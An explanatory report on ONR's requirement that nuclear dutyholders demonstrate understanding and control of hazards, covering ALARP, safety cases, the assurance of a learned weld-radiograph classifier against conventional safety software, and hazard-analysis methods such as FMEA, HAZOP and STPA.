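# Demonstrating effective understanding of hazards and their control in automated safety-critical systems

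## The duty to show that hazards are understood and controlled

Organisations that run dangerous installations have a legal duty to keep people safe. In many industries they also have a duty to show that they know what could cause harm and have it under control. An accident-free record is not enough to meet this second duty. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the nuclear regulator in Great Britain, sets out the duty in FP.4, the fourth of eight fundamental principles that its inspectors use to judge the safety of a site. FP.4 applies to the "dutyholder", the person or organisation legally responsible for safety. On a nuclear site that is the company holding the site licence, which may hire designers and contractors but cannot transfer the responsibility to them.

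ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), the current edition, says dutyholders must "demonstrate effective understanding and control of the hazards" on their sites through a "comprehensive and systematic process of safety assessment". The draft replacement, ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), published for consultation in July 2026, keeps the first half of that sentence but changes the second to require a "suitable and sufficient" assessment. British health and safety regulations already use that phrase for risk assessments in general, and it fits another theme of the draft, that the depth of a demonstration should grow with the risk. The practical difference may be small, because the draft adds directly below the new wording that the assessment should consider normal operation and all significant faults and hazards, and most people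 would call such an assessment comprehensive.

The consultation on the new edition closed on 18 September. ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles consultation 2026* (2026) gives December 2026 as the intended publication date, but by early December no final text had appeared. Until one does, the 2014 edition, with minor revisions made in January 2020, still applies. Neither edition is itself law. Most of the principles set out what a dutyholder "should" do, but the eight fundamental ones use "must" because they closely follow legal obligations.

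### The basic terms

A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm. A pipe that carries radioactive liquid and has a cracked weld is in such a state, even if it never leaks. ONR's guide for inspectors, *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, defines a hazard more broadly as anything with the potential to harm people, so the radioactive liquid would count too. The narrower definition is more useful for automated systems because engineers can ask what puts the system into the hazardous state and what would get it out.

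Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. A cracked pipe poses a small risk to workers if it is inside a sealed cell that nobody enters, and a larger one if it is beside a walkway. A control is anything that prevents a hazard, detects it or limits its harm, whether equipment, software, a procedure or a person. Inspecting the weld before the pipe enters service is a control, and so is an operator who closes a valve when an alarm sounds.

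Any control can fail, so nuclear designers provide several, which they call defence in depth. ONR follows the International Atomic Energy Agency in distinguishing five levels of defence. The right-hand column applies them to the pipe.

| Level | Aim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent failures by design | Generous wall thickness, qualified welders, weld inspection |
| 2 | Detect abnormal operation and stop it escalating | Leak detector and alarm |
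| 3 | Control the faults that the design allows for | Valves that close automatically |
| 4 | Control severe conditions beyond those faults | Accident procedures and back-up equipment |
| 5 | Limit the consequences of a release | Emergency response on and off the site |

The levels count as separate protection only if they fail independently. For example, one cloud of steam may disable two leak detectors of the same make. Where a design relies on duplicate equipment, ONR generally accepts no claimed rate of shared failure below one per 100,000 demands, and suggests that one in 10,000 or one in 1,000 may be more realistic for a complex or novel system.

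A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. For the pipe, the dutyholder might claim that a leak large enough to hurt anyone is very unlikely, and support the claim with weld records, valve tests and stress calculations. The standard nuclear site licence requires an adequate safety case.

British law defines "safe enough" by what is reasonably practicable. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", which regulators usually describe as reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In the leading case, Edwards v National Coal Board (1949), the appeal court weighed the risk against the time, trouble or money needed to avert it. An employer may decline a safety measure only if this sacrifice is grossly out of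 proportion to the risk, and the employer must prove that it is. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) essentially asks what more the dutyholder could do and why it should not do it.

If a second leak detector would avert harm to workers valued at £20,000 over the life of the plant, a price of £30,000 would exceed the benefit, but not grossly. John Locke, a former head of the Health and Safety Executive, suggested a factor of up to three for risks to workers, which would mean the operator should pay up to £60,000 for the detector. For risks to the public, he suggested a factor of about two where the risk is low and about ten where it is higher. No law fixes these factors. ONR treats the test of gross disproportion as mainly a matter of reasoned argument, supported by cost-benefit analysis, and disregards whether the dutyholder can afford the measure.

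Most dutyholders can avoid such calculations by following "relevant good practice", the controls that normally bring a familiar risk down to ALARP. For novel equipment, good practice is only a starting point. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), an account of trial discussions between regulators and nuclear companies, describes good practice for AI in the nuclear sector as still emerging and not yet supported by extensive use. A company that wants to rely on AI therefore has to build more of the argument itself.

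### Understanding, control and demonstration

FP.4 combines three duties, and an organisation can meet some of them but not others. It may understand a hazard but fail to control it. For example, its engineers may know which welds are corroding and when they will fail, but still be waiting for the money to replace them.

Control without understanding is harder to notice. A plant might run for twenty years without a leak because a slow start-up procedure happens to keep the pressure low. If nobody knows this or has recorded why the procedure is slow, a new manager could shorten it to save an hour and unknowingly remove the control. ONR warns that an absence of major accidents "does not necessarily indicate that risks are being adequately controlled".

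People can also understand a hazard and control it without being able to demonstrate either. A radiographer with thirty years' experience may judge weld films very well, but if only the radiographer knows the reasons for those judgements, nobody else can check them, and they are lost when the radiographer retires.

A safety case can look impressive even when little has been done to support it. ONR cautions in the 2026 draft that producing a safety case does not by itself make an installation safe, because the dutyholder must also carry out what the case requires. This still seems to be a concern. When ONR revised its safety case guidance in June 2026, its deputy director Colin Tait said the aim was to help dutyholders with "restoring their safety cases to their original purpose", as practical tools for managing risk (ONR, *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication*,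 2026).

The draft identifies the dutyholder, rather than the regulator, as the prime user of the demonstration. This includes directors who base decisions on the case, designers who provide the controls and staff who work within the limits it sets. Someone independent should also be able to review the case. It therefore needs to be clear to readers who did not write it.

### The analysis behind the demonstration

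ONR's guide for its inspectors, *Fundamental Principles of safety assessment* (2023), explains how a dutyholder can satisfy FP.4 and names three kinds of analysis.

In design basis analysis, engineers list the faults that the plant must withstand and check that it does so under unfavourable assumptions. The 2014 principles allow the list to omit internal faults expected less than about once in 100,000 years and natural events rarer than once in 10,000 years. For each remaining fault, the analysts assume that some part of the safety equipment also fails, that as much equipment is out for maintenance as the rules permit, and that the plant starts from the worst permitted state. For example, a plant might have one cooling pump running and three on standby, with rules that allow one standby pump to be out for repair. To analyse the loss of the running pump, the analysts assume that one standby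 pump is out for repair and another fails, then check whether the last can cool the plant alone. They also look for "cliff edges", where a slightly worse assumption would lead to a far worse outcome. Engineers use the results to set the plant's operating limits.

Probabilistic safety analysis uses best estimates instead of pessimistic ones. Analysts trace each fault through the possible combinations of equipment failure and human error and add up the frequencies. If the running pump stops once in ten years, and the standby pumps together fail to take over once in 10,000 attempts, the plant loses cooling from this cause about once in 100,000 years. Knowing how much each class of accident contributes can be as useful as knowing the total. ONR wants designers to notice when one class contributes disproportionately, which it takes to mean around a tenth of the overall risk or more.

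Severe accident analysis covers accidents worse than the design allows for and gives the dutyholder a basis for accident procedures and emergency plans. ONR expects nearly every significant safety submission to include design basis analysis, asks for probabilistic analysis where a plant is complex or its risks come near the numerical targets, and reserves severe accident analysis for high hazards. The new edition may loosen these expectations. In the consultation document that accompanies the draft, ONR (2026) describes more flexibility to use pessimistic analysis, probabilistic analysis or both.

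In the draft, ONR regards a risk of accidental death above 1 in 10,000 per year for any individual as unacceptable, and would not normally seek improvements if the risk is below 1 in 1,000,000. A dutyholder with a credible estimate of 1 in 2,000,000 can therefore expect few demands for improvement, but the estimate alone does not show that it meets its duty.

One reason is legal. The ALARP duty applies at every level of risk, so if a cheap valve would halve even this small risk, the dutyholder should fit it. The other is that a probabilistic analysis counts only the accident sequences that somebody thought of, so a careless search for faults can produce a lower risk estimate than a careful one. ONR says that apparent adherence to numerical criteria is not sufficient on its own. It finds probabilistic arguments for departing from good practice easier to accept when deterministic analysis also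 shows the departure to be safer. The 2026 draft renames the "numerical targets" as "risk indicators", which inspectors use to decide where to direct their attention.

Industry fairly complains that, without a number to settle the matter, a dutyholder may never know when to stop gathering evidence. The UK government's *Ways of Working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT* records that industry representatives struggled to decide when "enough evidence is enough", and that some responded with disproportionately conservative decisions, which in certain cases increased another risk. ONR's remedy is proportionality, meaning more rigour where the hazard or the uncertainty is greater. This is sensible, but it leaves the stopping point to judgement, and a dutyholder and an inspector can reasonably disagree.

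### The intelligent customer

A dutyholder often buys both the equipment its safety depends on and the evidence that the equipment works. ONR reads FP.4 as requiring the dutyholder to prove that it is an "intelligent customer" for that evidence, with enough knowledge of its own to judge what a supplier provides.

A supplier might advertise an automatic weld inspector with 98% accuracy. If 2% of welds are defective, a machine that passes every weld is 98% accurate but finds no defects. An intelligent customer would ask how many defective welds the supplier used in its tests, of what kinds and sizes, and how the machine performs on poorly exposed films. It would also need a say in later updates, since a software change can invalidate the evidence supplied with the first version. ONR notes that the skills to ask such questions about AI are currently limited within the nuclear sector, and that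 suppliers' intellectual property may prevent customers from getting answers. The dutyholder remains legally accountable even if the supplier does not cooperate.

### An AI that inspects welds

Automated weld inspection is also a real proposal, which Rolls-Royce Submarines and NNB Generation Company, the builder of the Hinkley Point C power station, brought to the discussions that ONR describes. At present a human radiographer examines radiographs of welds for pores, wormholes (elongated gas cavities) and places where the metal has not fused. Under the proposal, one AI component would sort the radiographs into "cleared" and "with defects", and a second would separate acceptable defects from those that need action. Developers train both on labelled images instead of writing rules for what a defect looks like, and the models do not change after training. ONR roughly estimates the benefit at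 £20 million for a typical new power station.

The AI can make two kinds of error. A false alarm, where it reports a defect that does not exist, wastes time and causes rework. A missed detection lets a defective weld into service, where it may leak radioactive material and so create, directly or indirectly, a nuclear safety hazard. Human review gives only limited protection against missed detections. ONR describes this review in two slightly different ways. In one, a qualified radiographer reviews every film with an actionable defect and looks at the cleared films only periodically. In the other, the radiographer reviews a sample of the AI's decisions. Either way, the radiographer does not review most of the cleared films, which are the ones that contain any missed defects.

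The project's target is a 90% probability of detecting actionable defects, at a 95% confidence level, which ONR calls the current industry standard. The confidence level means that a system whose true detection rate was below 90% would pass the test no more than one time in twenty. The target covers only missed detections. The developers train and test the models only on images of defects, so the tests cannot measure how often the AI would raise a false alarm on a sound weld.

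As an illustration separate from the project's target, suppose that 20 of 1,000 welds have an unacceptable defect and the AI misses 2 of them. People re-read 10% of the films the AI cleared and spot 80% of the missed defects on those films. On average, the re-reading catches only 0.16 of the 2 missed defects (2 × 0.10 × 0.80), so about 1.84 defective welds per 1,000 enter service. If the limit is 1 per 1,000, the arrangement fails. The AI's score of 18 defects out of 20 matches the 90% in the project's target, but it doesn't show that the target is met, because at 95% confidence it is compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 72%.

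Meeting the limit would not settle whether the risk is ALARP. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025), which also uses automated weld radiograph classification as its example, defines the risk of using a model as the expected consequence of its incorrect or otherwise unhelpful outputs. The paper weighs that risk against the model's benefits and takes account of the risk in existing practice. Human radiographers also miss defects, and a dutyholder that does not know how many they miss has no baseline for judging the AI.

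## How learned behaviour changes the evidence

Most safety software follows a specification that engineers wrote beforehand, and the usual methods of judging the software depend on that specification. A simple program that stops a tank from overheating shows how these methods work, and the AI that inspects weld radiographs shows how they are affected when software learns its behaviour from data.

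### Evidence for a temperature trip

Suppose an electrically heated tank holds radioactive liquid and its seals fail above 120 °C. (All numbers for the tank are illustrative.) The hazard is liquid hotter than 120 °C. To control it, engineers fit a trip, an automatic device that shuts equipment down when a measurement reaches a set value. Here the trip is a small program that cuts power to the heater.

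The engineers first have to decide when the program should act. In the worst fault they can foresee, the liquid warms by 1 °C per second. The sensor takes two seconds to register a change, the program up to one second to respond and the switch another two seconds to cut the power, so the liquid warms by 5 °C before the heating stops. The sensor may also read 2 °C too low. A trip set at 110 °C could let the liquid reach 117 °C (110 + 2 + 5), which leaves a margin of 3 °C. The safety requirement is therefore that the program must signal the switch to open within one second of the reading reaching 110 °C.

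In the design, three sensors measure the temperature and the program acts when any two read 110 °C or more, so one faulty sensor can neither block a trip nor cause one. A physically impossible reading counts as a vote to shut down. A programmer turns this into perhaps fifty lines of code. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for its inspectors, recommends code that people can follow easily, with meaningful names, no clever tricks and statements nested no more than four deep. It also recommends a "watchdog", separate hardware that makes the system safe if the program stops running properly.

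People who did not write the code then compare it with the design line by line. They also use static analysis, which examines a program without running it, to look for errors such as a variable with no starting value. Testers feed in simulated readings just below, at and just above 110 °C, and repeat the tests with failed sensors. They need fewer tests because they can read the code. If the program compares each reading with 110, and it trips at 110 °C but not at 109 °C, they don't need to test 137 °C.

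Each piece of evidence refers back to the one before it, which engineers call traceability. A tester can say which line of code a test exercises, which part of the design that line carries out, and which requirement and hazard lie behind it. Traceability is just as useful when something changes. If analysts discovered a fault that warms the liquid by 2 °C per second, the same calculation would give 122 °C. Engineers would have to lower the set value to 105 °C to restore the margin, and they would know which number to change in the code and which tests to repeat.

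### What ONR expects of safety software

Engineers can often estimate the reliability of a mechanical part from how often similar parts have worn out or broken. Programs fail instead because of mistakes in the requirements, design or code, and each mistake produces the same failure whenever the same conditions arise. Engineers call these failures systematic. Three computers running the same faulty program will fail together, so adding copies does not help. ONR considers most computer-based safety systems too complex for traditional reliability assessment, and asks instead for two bodies of evidence, which it calls legs.

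"Production excellence" is evidence that the supplier developed the system well, from the first specification to the working product. The supplier should follow recognised standards, run a modern quality management system and test every function. People who had no part in the specification or design should check that each stage meets the requirements of the previous stage, and that the complete system meets its specification. After installation, a demonstration should show that the system works with the real plant.

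"Independent confidence-building measures" are checks on the finished product by a team independent of the supplier. For the trip, the team might run a different static analysis tool on the final code, check whether 110 °C follows from the hazard analysis, and assess whether the supplier's tests covered every function. ONR wants the team to use different methods from the supplier's where it reasonably can, because repeating the supplier's methods may miss the same mistakes.

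Strong evidence in one leg may reduce what ONR expects of the other, but both have to be sound. If the independent team finds many faults, the supplier's process has probably let through others of the same kind. The dutyholder then has to re-examine the process and repeat enough of the independent checks to restore confidence, as well as correcting the faults already found. ONR keeps both legs, in a shorter form, in the 2026 draft of its principles and lets the depth of the independent assessment vary with the reliability the dutyholder claims.

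ONR also limits the reliability a dutyholder may claim, measured as the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a system does not work when needed. Without a robust justification, the dutyholder should claim no better than about three failures in ten demands. The dutyholder uses the two legs to justify a better figure. ONR considers one failure in 10,000 demands the best figure that current techniques can justify for a single computer-based safety system, though it accepts that advances in software engineering could support a lower one.

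A dutyholder also cannot easily get round the limits by multiplying several weak claims together. If three minor systems each failed independently on three demands in ten, all three would fail together on about one demand in 37. ONR would normally credit the group with no better than about one failure in ten demands, because it is difficult to tell whether the same kind of software error could affect all three.

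### The same steps for learned behaviour

*Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study by the consultancy Adelard for ONR, explains why this approach does not transfer easily to learned components. The table compares the trip with the weld AI at each step.

| Step | Temperature trip | Weld AI |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Signal the switch within one second at 110 °C | Find unacceptable defects at a stated rate |
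| Specification | A document that engineers wrote | Labelled radiographs |
| Design | Each part serves a stated requirement | Training sets numbers that nobody chose individually |
| Review | Reviewers can read the behaviour in the code | Reviewers can read the code but not the behaviour |
| Test | Results at the edges support claims about the values between | Results on one film may not hold for a similar film |
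| Failure | Engineers can trace the cause | Developers estimate a rate |
| Repair | Change the faulty part and repeat the affected tests | Retrain the model and repeat all the tests |

Engineers can state what the weld AI is for, but not what it should do with every possible radiograph. A welding standard may limit the size of a pore, but it does not define which patterns of grey on a film are pores and which are dust, scratches or uneven exposure. Adelard points out that without a complete specification, nobody can list every possible failure. The AI would certainly fail a requirement to report every unacceptable defect, so developers have to state an acceptable error rate instead.

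The training process adjusts the model until its answers mostly match the labelled examples, so in practice the training data become the specification, including any mistakes in them. Suppose the written requirement forbids weld pores larger than 3 mm, but one of the radiographers who labelled the films routinely passed pores of up to 4 mm. The model may then pass some welds that violate the requirement, and no document would show this.

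The data can also contain patterns that nobody meant to include. Adelard gives the example of medical images in which most of the positive cases came from one hospital. A model trained on them might respond to the hospital's name on the image rather than to the abnormality. The equivalent for welds could be a marker that one workshop puts on its films.

Anyone can find the number 110 in the trip and explain why it is there. A neural network that reads images may contain millions of numbers, called weights, and no single weight stands for a pore or a 3 mm limit. Adelard considers it often very difficult, or even meaningless, to attribute such a model's errors to a specific part of it. Changing the order of the training examples can produce a noticeably different model. A small decision tree is also a learned model, but it is easier to review because it is a series of simple questions that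 can be read much like ordinary code. However, it may perform the task less well.

Reviewers can still examine the software that runs the model. For instance, static analysis can show that the software will not crash while processing a film. This is useful evidence, but the model can still miss a third of all cracks even if the software runs perfectly.

Most of the evidence about behaviour must therefore come from testing, which is less informative here than it was for the trip. The trip's testers knew that its behaviour changed at 110 °C and nowhere else. The weld AI's testers cannot locate the boundary between cleared and defective films, because nobody has defined it, and they cannot assume that the model will treat two similar films alike. ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), an earlier study by Adelard, gives an example of a model that passes all its tests but gives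 wrong answers in two regions between the test points.

Testing every input is impossible. If a scanned film has a million pixels, each in one of 256 shades of grey, the number of possible images has more than two million digits. Almost all of these images would be meaningless noise, but nobody can specify exactly which ones could be real radiographs.

### Failures that only look random

A model that is fixed after training always gives the same answer for the same image, so its failures are systematic, like those of the trip. But Adelard finds it more practical to treat them as random, because engineers cannot describe precisely which images cause them. They know that the AI misses one defect in ten, but not whether it misses, say, a certain kind of defect in thick welds.

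This rate depends on the mix of films as well as on the model. Suppose that, of the 20 unacceptable defects in the weld example, the AI found all 18 pores but missed the 2 places where the metal had not fused. A new welding method might produce 10 defects of each kind. The AI would then miss 10 of 20 instead of 2, even though its weights had not changed. Someone could have predicted this from the cause of the failures, but not from the rate alone.

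Treating the failures as random can also make repeating an inspection seem more useful than it is. A tired radiographer who misses a defect may notice it on a second look, but the AI will miss it each time it receives the same image, as will every copy of the model.

In statistical testing, testers run a system on many inputs that represent real use and count the failures. ONR highly recommends this for computer-based safety systems, but it wants the case for conventional software to depend mainly on analysis of the design and code, with statistics in support. The case for a learned component has to depend mainly on statistics.

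Repairs are also harder. To make the weld AI better at finding incomplete fusion, its developers might add 50 films of such welds and train it again. The new model could give different answers on any film, and could miss pores that the old model found. Adelard expects such changes to introduce further errors, and says nobody can currently predict the effects of the changes except in the simplest models. Developers would therefore usually have to test the retrained model from the beginning.

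All this weakens both legs that ONR expects. Software standards are valuable largely because they help people avoid mistakes, or find and remove them at the next stage. Standards for AI are newer and may date quickly, though that could improve with time. The more serious problem is that even a good standard would achieve less, because developers cannot trace how a choice about data or training leads to a particular error. Independent checks on the trained model are also weaker, since they often amount to testing it from the outside. If both legs depend on the same kind of test, perhaps with labels from the same radiographers, one mistake could mislead both the supplier and the independent team.

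Some ordinary practice still applies. Developers can follow a defined process and keep exact records of the data, software and settings used to build each version, so that someone else can reproduce the model. Adelard sees little need to handle this kind of record-keeping differently than for conventional systems.

### Whether a full specification would make learning unnecessary

Adelard also argues more generally that if engineers could work out the right output for every possible input, they could probably build the function without AI. Developers turn to learning because they cannot write such a specification, so its absence is normal and does not mean that they were careless.

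This is convincing for tasks such as reading radiographs. It is weaker where engineers can define the right answer but need too much time or memory to produce it. For example, designers of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, calculated the best manoeuvre for a very large number of combinations of position and speed and stored the results in a table of about two gigabytes. Researchers then trained small neural networks to reproduce the table in a few megabytes. Testers could use the table as a specification and compare the networks with it entry by entry, although the networks could still behave unexpectedly between entries.

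Some tasks also have answers that are easy to check but hard to find. For example, a learned planner might propose a path for a robot arm through a crowded cell. A short conventional program can check that the path avoids every known obstacle and keeps the arm within its joint limits, even if no one can write a program that finds equally good paths. Engineers who write this check have specified what makes a path safe without specifying which path the planner should choose.

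The argument is most useful to developers for deciding how much of a system should be learned. The weld project's second model, for example, decides which defects need action. If the standard sets a limit of 3 mm and another part of the system has already measured the pore, one line of code can apply the limit. The developers could then use learning only to read and measure images, and keep the decision about acceptability traceable.

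A more complete specification makes a learned component easier to test, but it also makes it harder for dutyholders to explain why they need one. ONR expects them to justify using any computer in a safety system, because computers add complexity. Adelard thinks it may be difficult to show that using AI reduces the risk to ALARP where a conventional system can do the job adequately.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

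Defenders of learned components can fairly point out that conventional specifications are incomplete too. The Boeing 737 MAX is a well-known example. Its MCAS software pushed the nose down when a sensor showed that it was pointing too high relative to the oncoming air. The software used only one of the aircraft's two such sensors at a time. False readings triggered it repeatedly on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

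MCAS did what its specification required for the readings it received. The mistake was in the hazard assessment. Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated when it should not, and assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and quickly correct it with a standard procedure. Boeing therefore rated the failure in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic".

The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by reproducing the movement of the tail surface that MCAS controls. Boeing had not simulated the false sensor reading, which in the accidents also set off several other warnings. The crews had to make sense of all of these at once, and did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

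With the tank, too, every test of the trip could trace back to the requirement, and the seals could still fail at 100 °C because someone had misread the manufacturer's data. Traceability shows that engineers built what they specified, but the specification itself may be wrong.

Learned behaviour is still harder to justify than specified behaviour. A learned version of MCAS would have depended on the same assumption about pilots, and its developers would also have had to establish what it did. After the crashes, the written specification let investigators identify the assumption that had failed and let Boeing change particular rules. The revised program compares both sensors, acts only once each time the nose rises too far, and cannot move the tail surface further than pilots can counter with the control column. With a learned controller, Boeing would have had to retrain the model without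 knowing what else would change, or put written limits around it.

### How much reliability anyone can demonstrate

Adelard concludes that a learned component cannot currently be as reliable as conventional software. It attributes this to the difficulty of defining the expected behaviour and to the limits of testing, which it regards as effectively insurmountable with current technology except in the simplest applications. It bases its conclusion on how developers build and test such components, not on measurements of a particular one.

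The study says in one place that AI components cannot achieve the reliability of conventional software, and in another that nobody can show that they do. Its reasons better support the second, weaker claim. A weld AI might miss only one defect in 10,000, but its developers would struggle to prove it without a specification or a readable design. The difference hardly matters to a dutyholder, whose duty is to demonstrate control. It matters more to researchers, because if the weaker claim is right, better evidence could raise the limit on the reliability that can be demonstrated, even if the models stayed the same.

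The weld project's 90% target allows the AI to miss one defect in ten, which is a thousand times worse than the best figure ONR would accept for the trip. However, the weld AI would take over work that radiographers do now, rather than replace a trip. Adelard accepts that a dutyholder may be able to justify AI where it removes more risk than it introduces, provided the remaining risk is tolerable and ALARP.

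ONR is slightly more optimistic. In its 2026 account of the trial discussions on AI, it says that the research has not yet found a suitable way to assure AI whose failure would have significant consequences, but adds that it is "now seeing indications" that suitable safety and architectural design may allow an adequate demonstration in some applications. This is a single sentence in an annex, and ONR states that the document is not a formal regulatory position, so a dutyholder could not rely on it as a promise.

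The two views are compatible, because Adelard's conclusion concerns the learned component and ONR's remark concerns the whole system. Adelard expects a safety case to concentrate on how the wider system tolerates or corrects the component's failures. For example, if a learned controller adjusted the tank's heater to save energy, the conventional trip would still cut the power at 110 °C. The dutyholder could then claim a low failure rate for the trip without claiming one for the controller. The weld AI is harder to protect, because any device that could recognise a defect it missed would also have to read radiographs.

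## Finding the hazards

A dutyholder can plan controls only for hazards that someone has identified. For an automated system, the search has to cover equipment faults, human mistakes, and situations that the system handles badly even though every part works as designed. The analysts need a complete description of the system before they start, because they are unlikely to consider what could go wrong with anything missing from it.

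### Describing the system

The description starts with a boundary. In their handbook on STPA, one of the methods explained below, Leveson and Thomas (2018) advise drawing it around the parts over which the designers have some control. For example, the designers of a nuclear power station can control whether it releases radioactive material, but not the wind or the location of the nearest town.

A useful system boundary includes the X-ray equipment, the scanner that digitises the films, the weld AI model, the radiographers who re-read some of the cleared films, the database that stores the results and the staff who release welds for service. A boundary around the model alone would leave out most of what can go wrong. The welding itself can stay outside, provided the system description records the expected welding methods.

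Analysts next describe the operating conditions, and the difficulty is deciding how much detail to include. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, give the example of an office robot whose description lists "walls" and "doors". This is too coarse, because a laser sensor may not detect a translucent door. Too much detail, however, produces too many combinations to consider. If analysts describe each weld film by five features, such as wall thickness and exposure, and each feature has five possible values, there are already 3,125 combinations.

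The description should also cover people and equipment that have no part in the task but may affect it. A cleaner might wipe the scanner's glass with the wrong fluid, or a backup program might rename image files overnight.

The description should also cover how any learned component was trained. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) extends the analysis to the control that people exercise during development, such as choosing the training data. Analysts who looked only at the installed equipment would not discover that a radiographer had labelled 4 mm pores as acceptable in the training data.

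### Failure modes and effects analysis

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts start with the parts and work upwards. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) divides the procedure into four steps: setting the scope, listing the ways each part can fail, working out the causes and effects of each failure, and scoring it for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. Multiplying the three scores gives a priority number.

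Suppose some of the light sensors in the weld scanner fail and leave a blank stripe across every image. The AI could not detect a crack hidden by the stripe. On scales of 1 to 5, the analysts might score this failure 5 for severity, 2 for frequency and 4 for difficulty of detection, which multiply to 40 out of a possible 125. A simple program that rejects images with blank stripes could reduce the detection score to 1 and the product to 10. The numbers only rank the failures, so a score of 40 does not mean four times the risk of a score of 10.

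FMEA is useful because it makes analysts go through every part, including the dull ones they would probably skip in a broader discussion. It is less helpful for the AI model. Analysts can write "misses a defect" as a failure mode and "weld leaks" as its effect, but they have no broken part to name as the cause, and the worksheet does little to help them work out which defects the model would miss.

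### HAZOP

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method the chemical company ICI developed for its plants, starts from what the system should do. A team with varied expertise combines each function in turn with guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "part of" and "other than", to prompt ideas about how the system's actual behaviour might deviate from what was intended. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) gives a simple example in which the item is a valve, the parameter is flow and the guide words are "too much".

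For the weld AI, the intended behaviour might be that every weld has the correct result in its record before anyone releases the weld for service.

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| No | The AI returns no result | Staff take the blank entry to mean "cleared" |
| Part of | The film shows only part of the weld | The AI clears a weld with a defect outside the picture |
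| Other than | The result goes into another weld's record | A defective weld enters service and staff repair a sound one |
| Late | The result arrives after installation | Repair is harder, and managers may put it off |

The misplaced result is a hazard that an FMEA can easily miss. If two workshops gave their films the same number, the result would end up in the wrong record even if the scanner, the AI and the database all worked perfectly.

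The standard guide words suit flows and pressures better than software, so analysts often adapt them. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) uses a version of HAZOP for software and widens the guide word "value", which originally meant that information was wrong, to include misinterpreted sensor data and excessive force from the robot. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) represents each function of such a system as a "node" with its own attributes and combines the guide words with those attributes.

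*Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (2016) points out that no systematic procedure exists for choosing the guide words. The result therefore depends heavily on the team. The work also grows quickly. A system with 20 functions, five attributes for each and ten guide words has 1,000 possible deviations, which would take a team more than 80 hours at five minutes each.

### STPA

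System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson has developed since 2004, treats safety as a matter of control. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a control structure, a diagram showing who or what gives commands to whom, and what information comes back. For every command they consider four ways in which it could be unsafe:

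- nobody gives it when the system needs it
- someone gives it when it does harm
- it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order
- it stops too soon or lasts too long.

Finally, they write scenarios that explain how each unsafe command could occur and how the system might fail to carry out a safe one.

In the weld example, the loss is harm to people from a leak, and the hazard is a pipe in service with an unacceptable defect. The AI clears welds, radiographers can overrule it, and a supervisor decides what share of the cleared films the radiographers re-read. The supervisor judges how many defects the AI misses mainly from the number that the radiographers find. One unsafe command would be to cut this share from 10% to 5% while the AI is missing too many defects.

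Even a careful supervisor could make this mistake in the example. The radiographers find 0.16 missed defects per 1,000 welds, or about one in 6,250, and by the time they find one, 11 or 12 defective welds will have entered service. In a batch of 5,000 welds, they would find no missed defects almost half the time. From that record, a supervisor might reasonably conclude that the AI was excellent and the re-reading was a waste of effort.

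No equipment fails in this scenario and everyone follows the procedure, so an FMEA of the equipment would not reveal it. A HAZOP team could find it, but only if they included the supervisor's decision among the functions. In STPA, the diagram already shows the decision and the information it is based on.

### Studies that compare the methods

Leveson and Thomas write that in each of many evaluations, STPA found every cause that the traditional methods found, plus many others, and took much less time and money. They advocate the method, so independent readers should want to see the comparisons.

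Abdulkhaleq and Wagner ran a controlled experiment with 21 students at the University of Stuttgart, most of whom had little experience of safety analysis. They randomly divided the students into three groups of seven. Each group analysed train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system, using a different method for each. The methods were FMEA, STPA and fault tree analysis, in which analysts start from an accident and work back through the combinations of events that could cause it. The researchers counted the software safety requirements that each group wrote.

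| Method | Share of requirements | Share of requirement types | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 30% | 88 |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 |

STPA produced the most requirements but took the longest, which contradicts the claim that it costs less. It produced only about 10% more requirements per minute than FMEA. The figures in the second column add up to 100%, so they appear to be each method's share of everything the students wrote. The researchers had no list of real hazards to compare with, so the figures do not show what proportion of those hazards the students found. Each method's result comes from only three group reports.

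Experienced people may see less difference between methods. *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining* describes three one-day workshops that Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues held in 2021 on automated trucks, automated underground mining and a remotely controlled coal plant. Eight or nine people from the industry attended each one. They tried FMEA with an added ranking of how critical each failure is, STPA, a general hazard discussion called HAZID, and SAfER, which examines the strategies people use to make decisions.

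All four methods produced similar information. Participants' average effectiveness ratings ranged from 3.70 out of 5 for FMEA to 3.96 for SAfER, with STPA at 3.83. They found STPA the hardest to learn. The differences in ratings are too small to show much about which method is most effective, particularly as the groups had little more than an hour for each method and did not always finish. Participants also used HAZID first and STPA last, so they had already discussed the same system three times before starting STPA. Hassall and colleagues conclude that no single method is enough and suggest combining parts of several.

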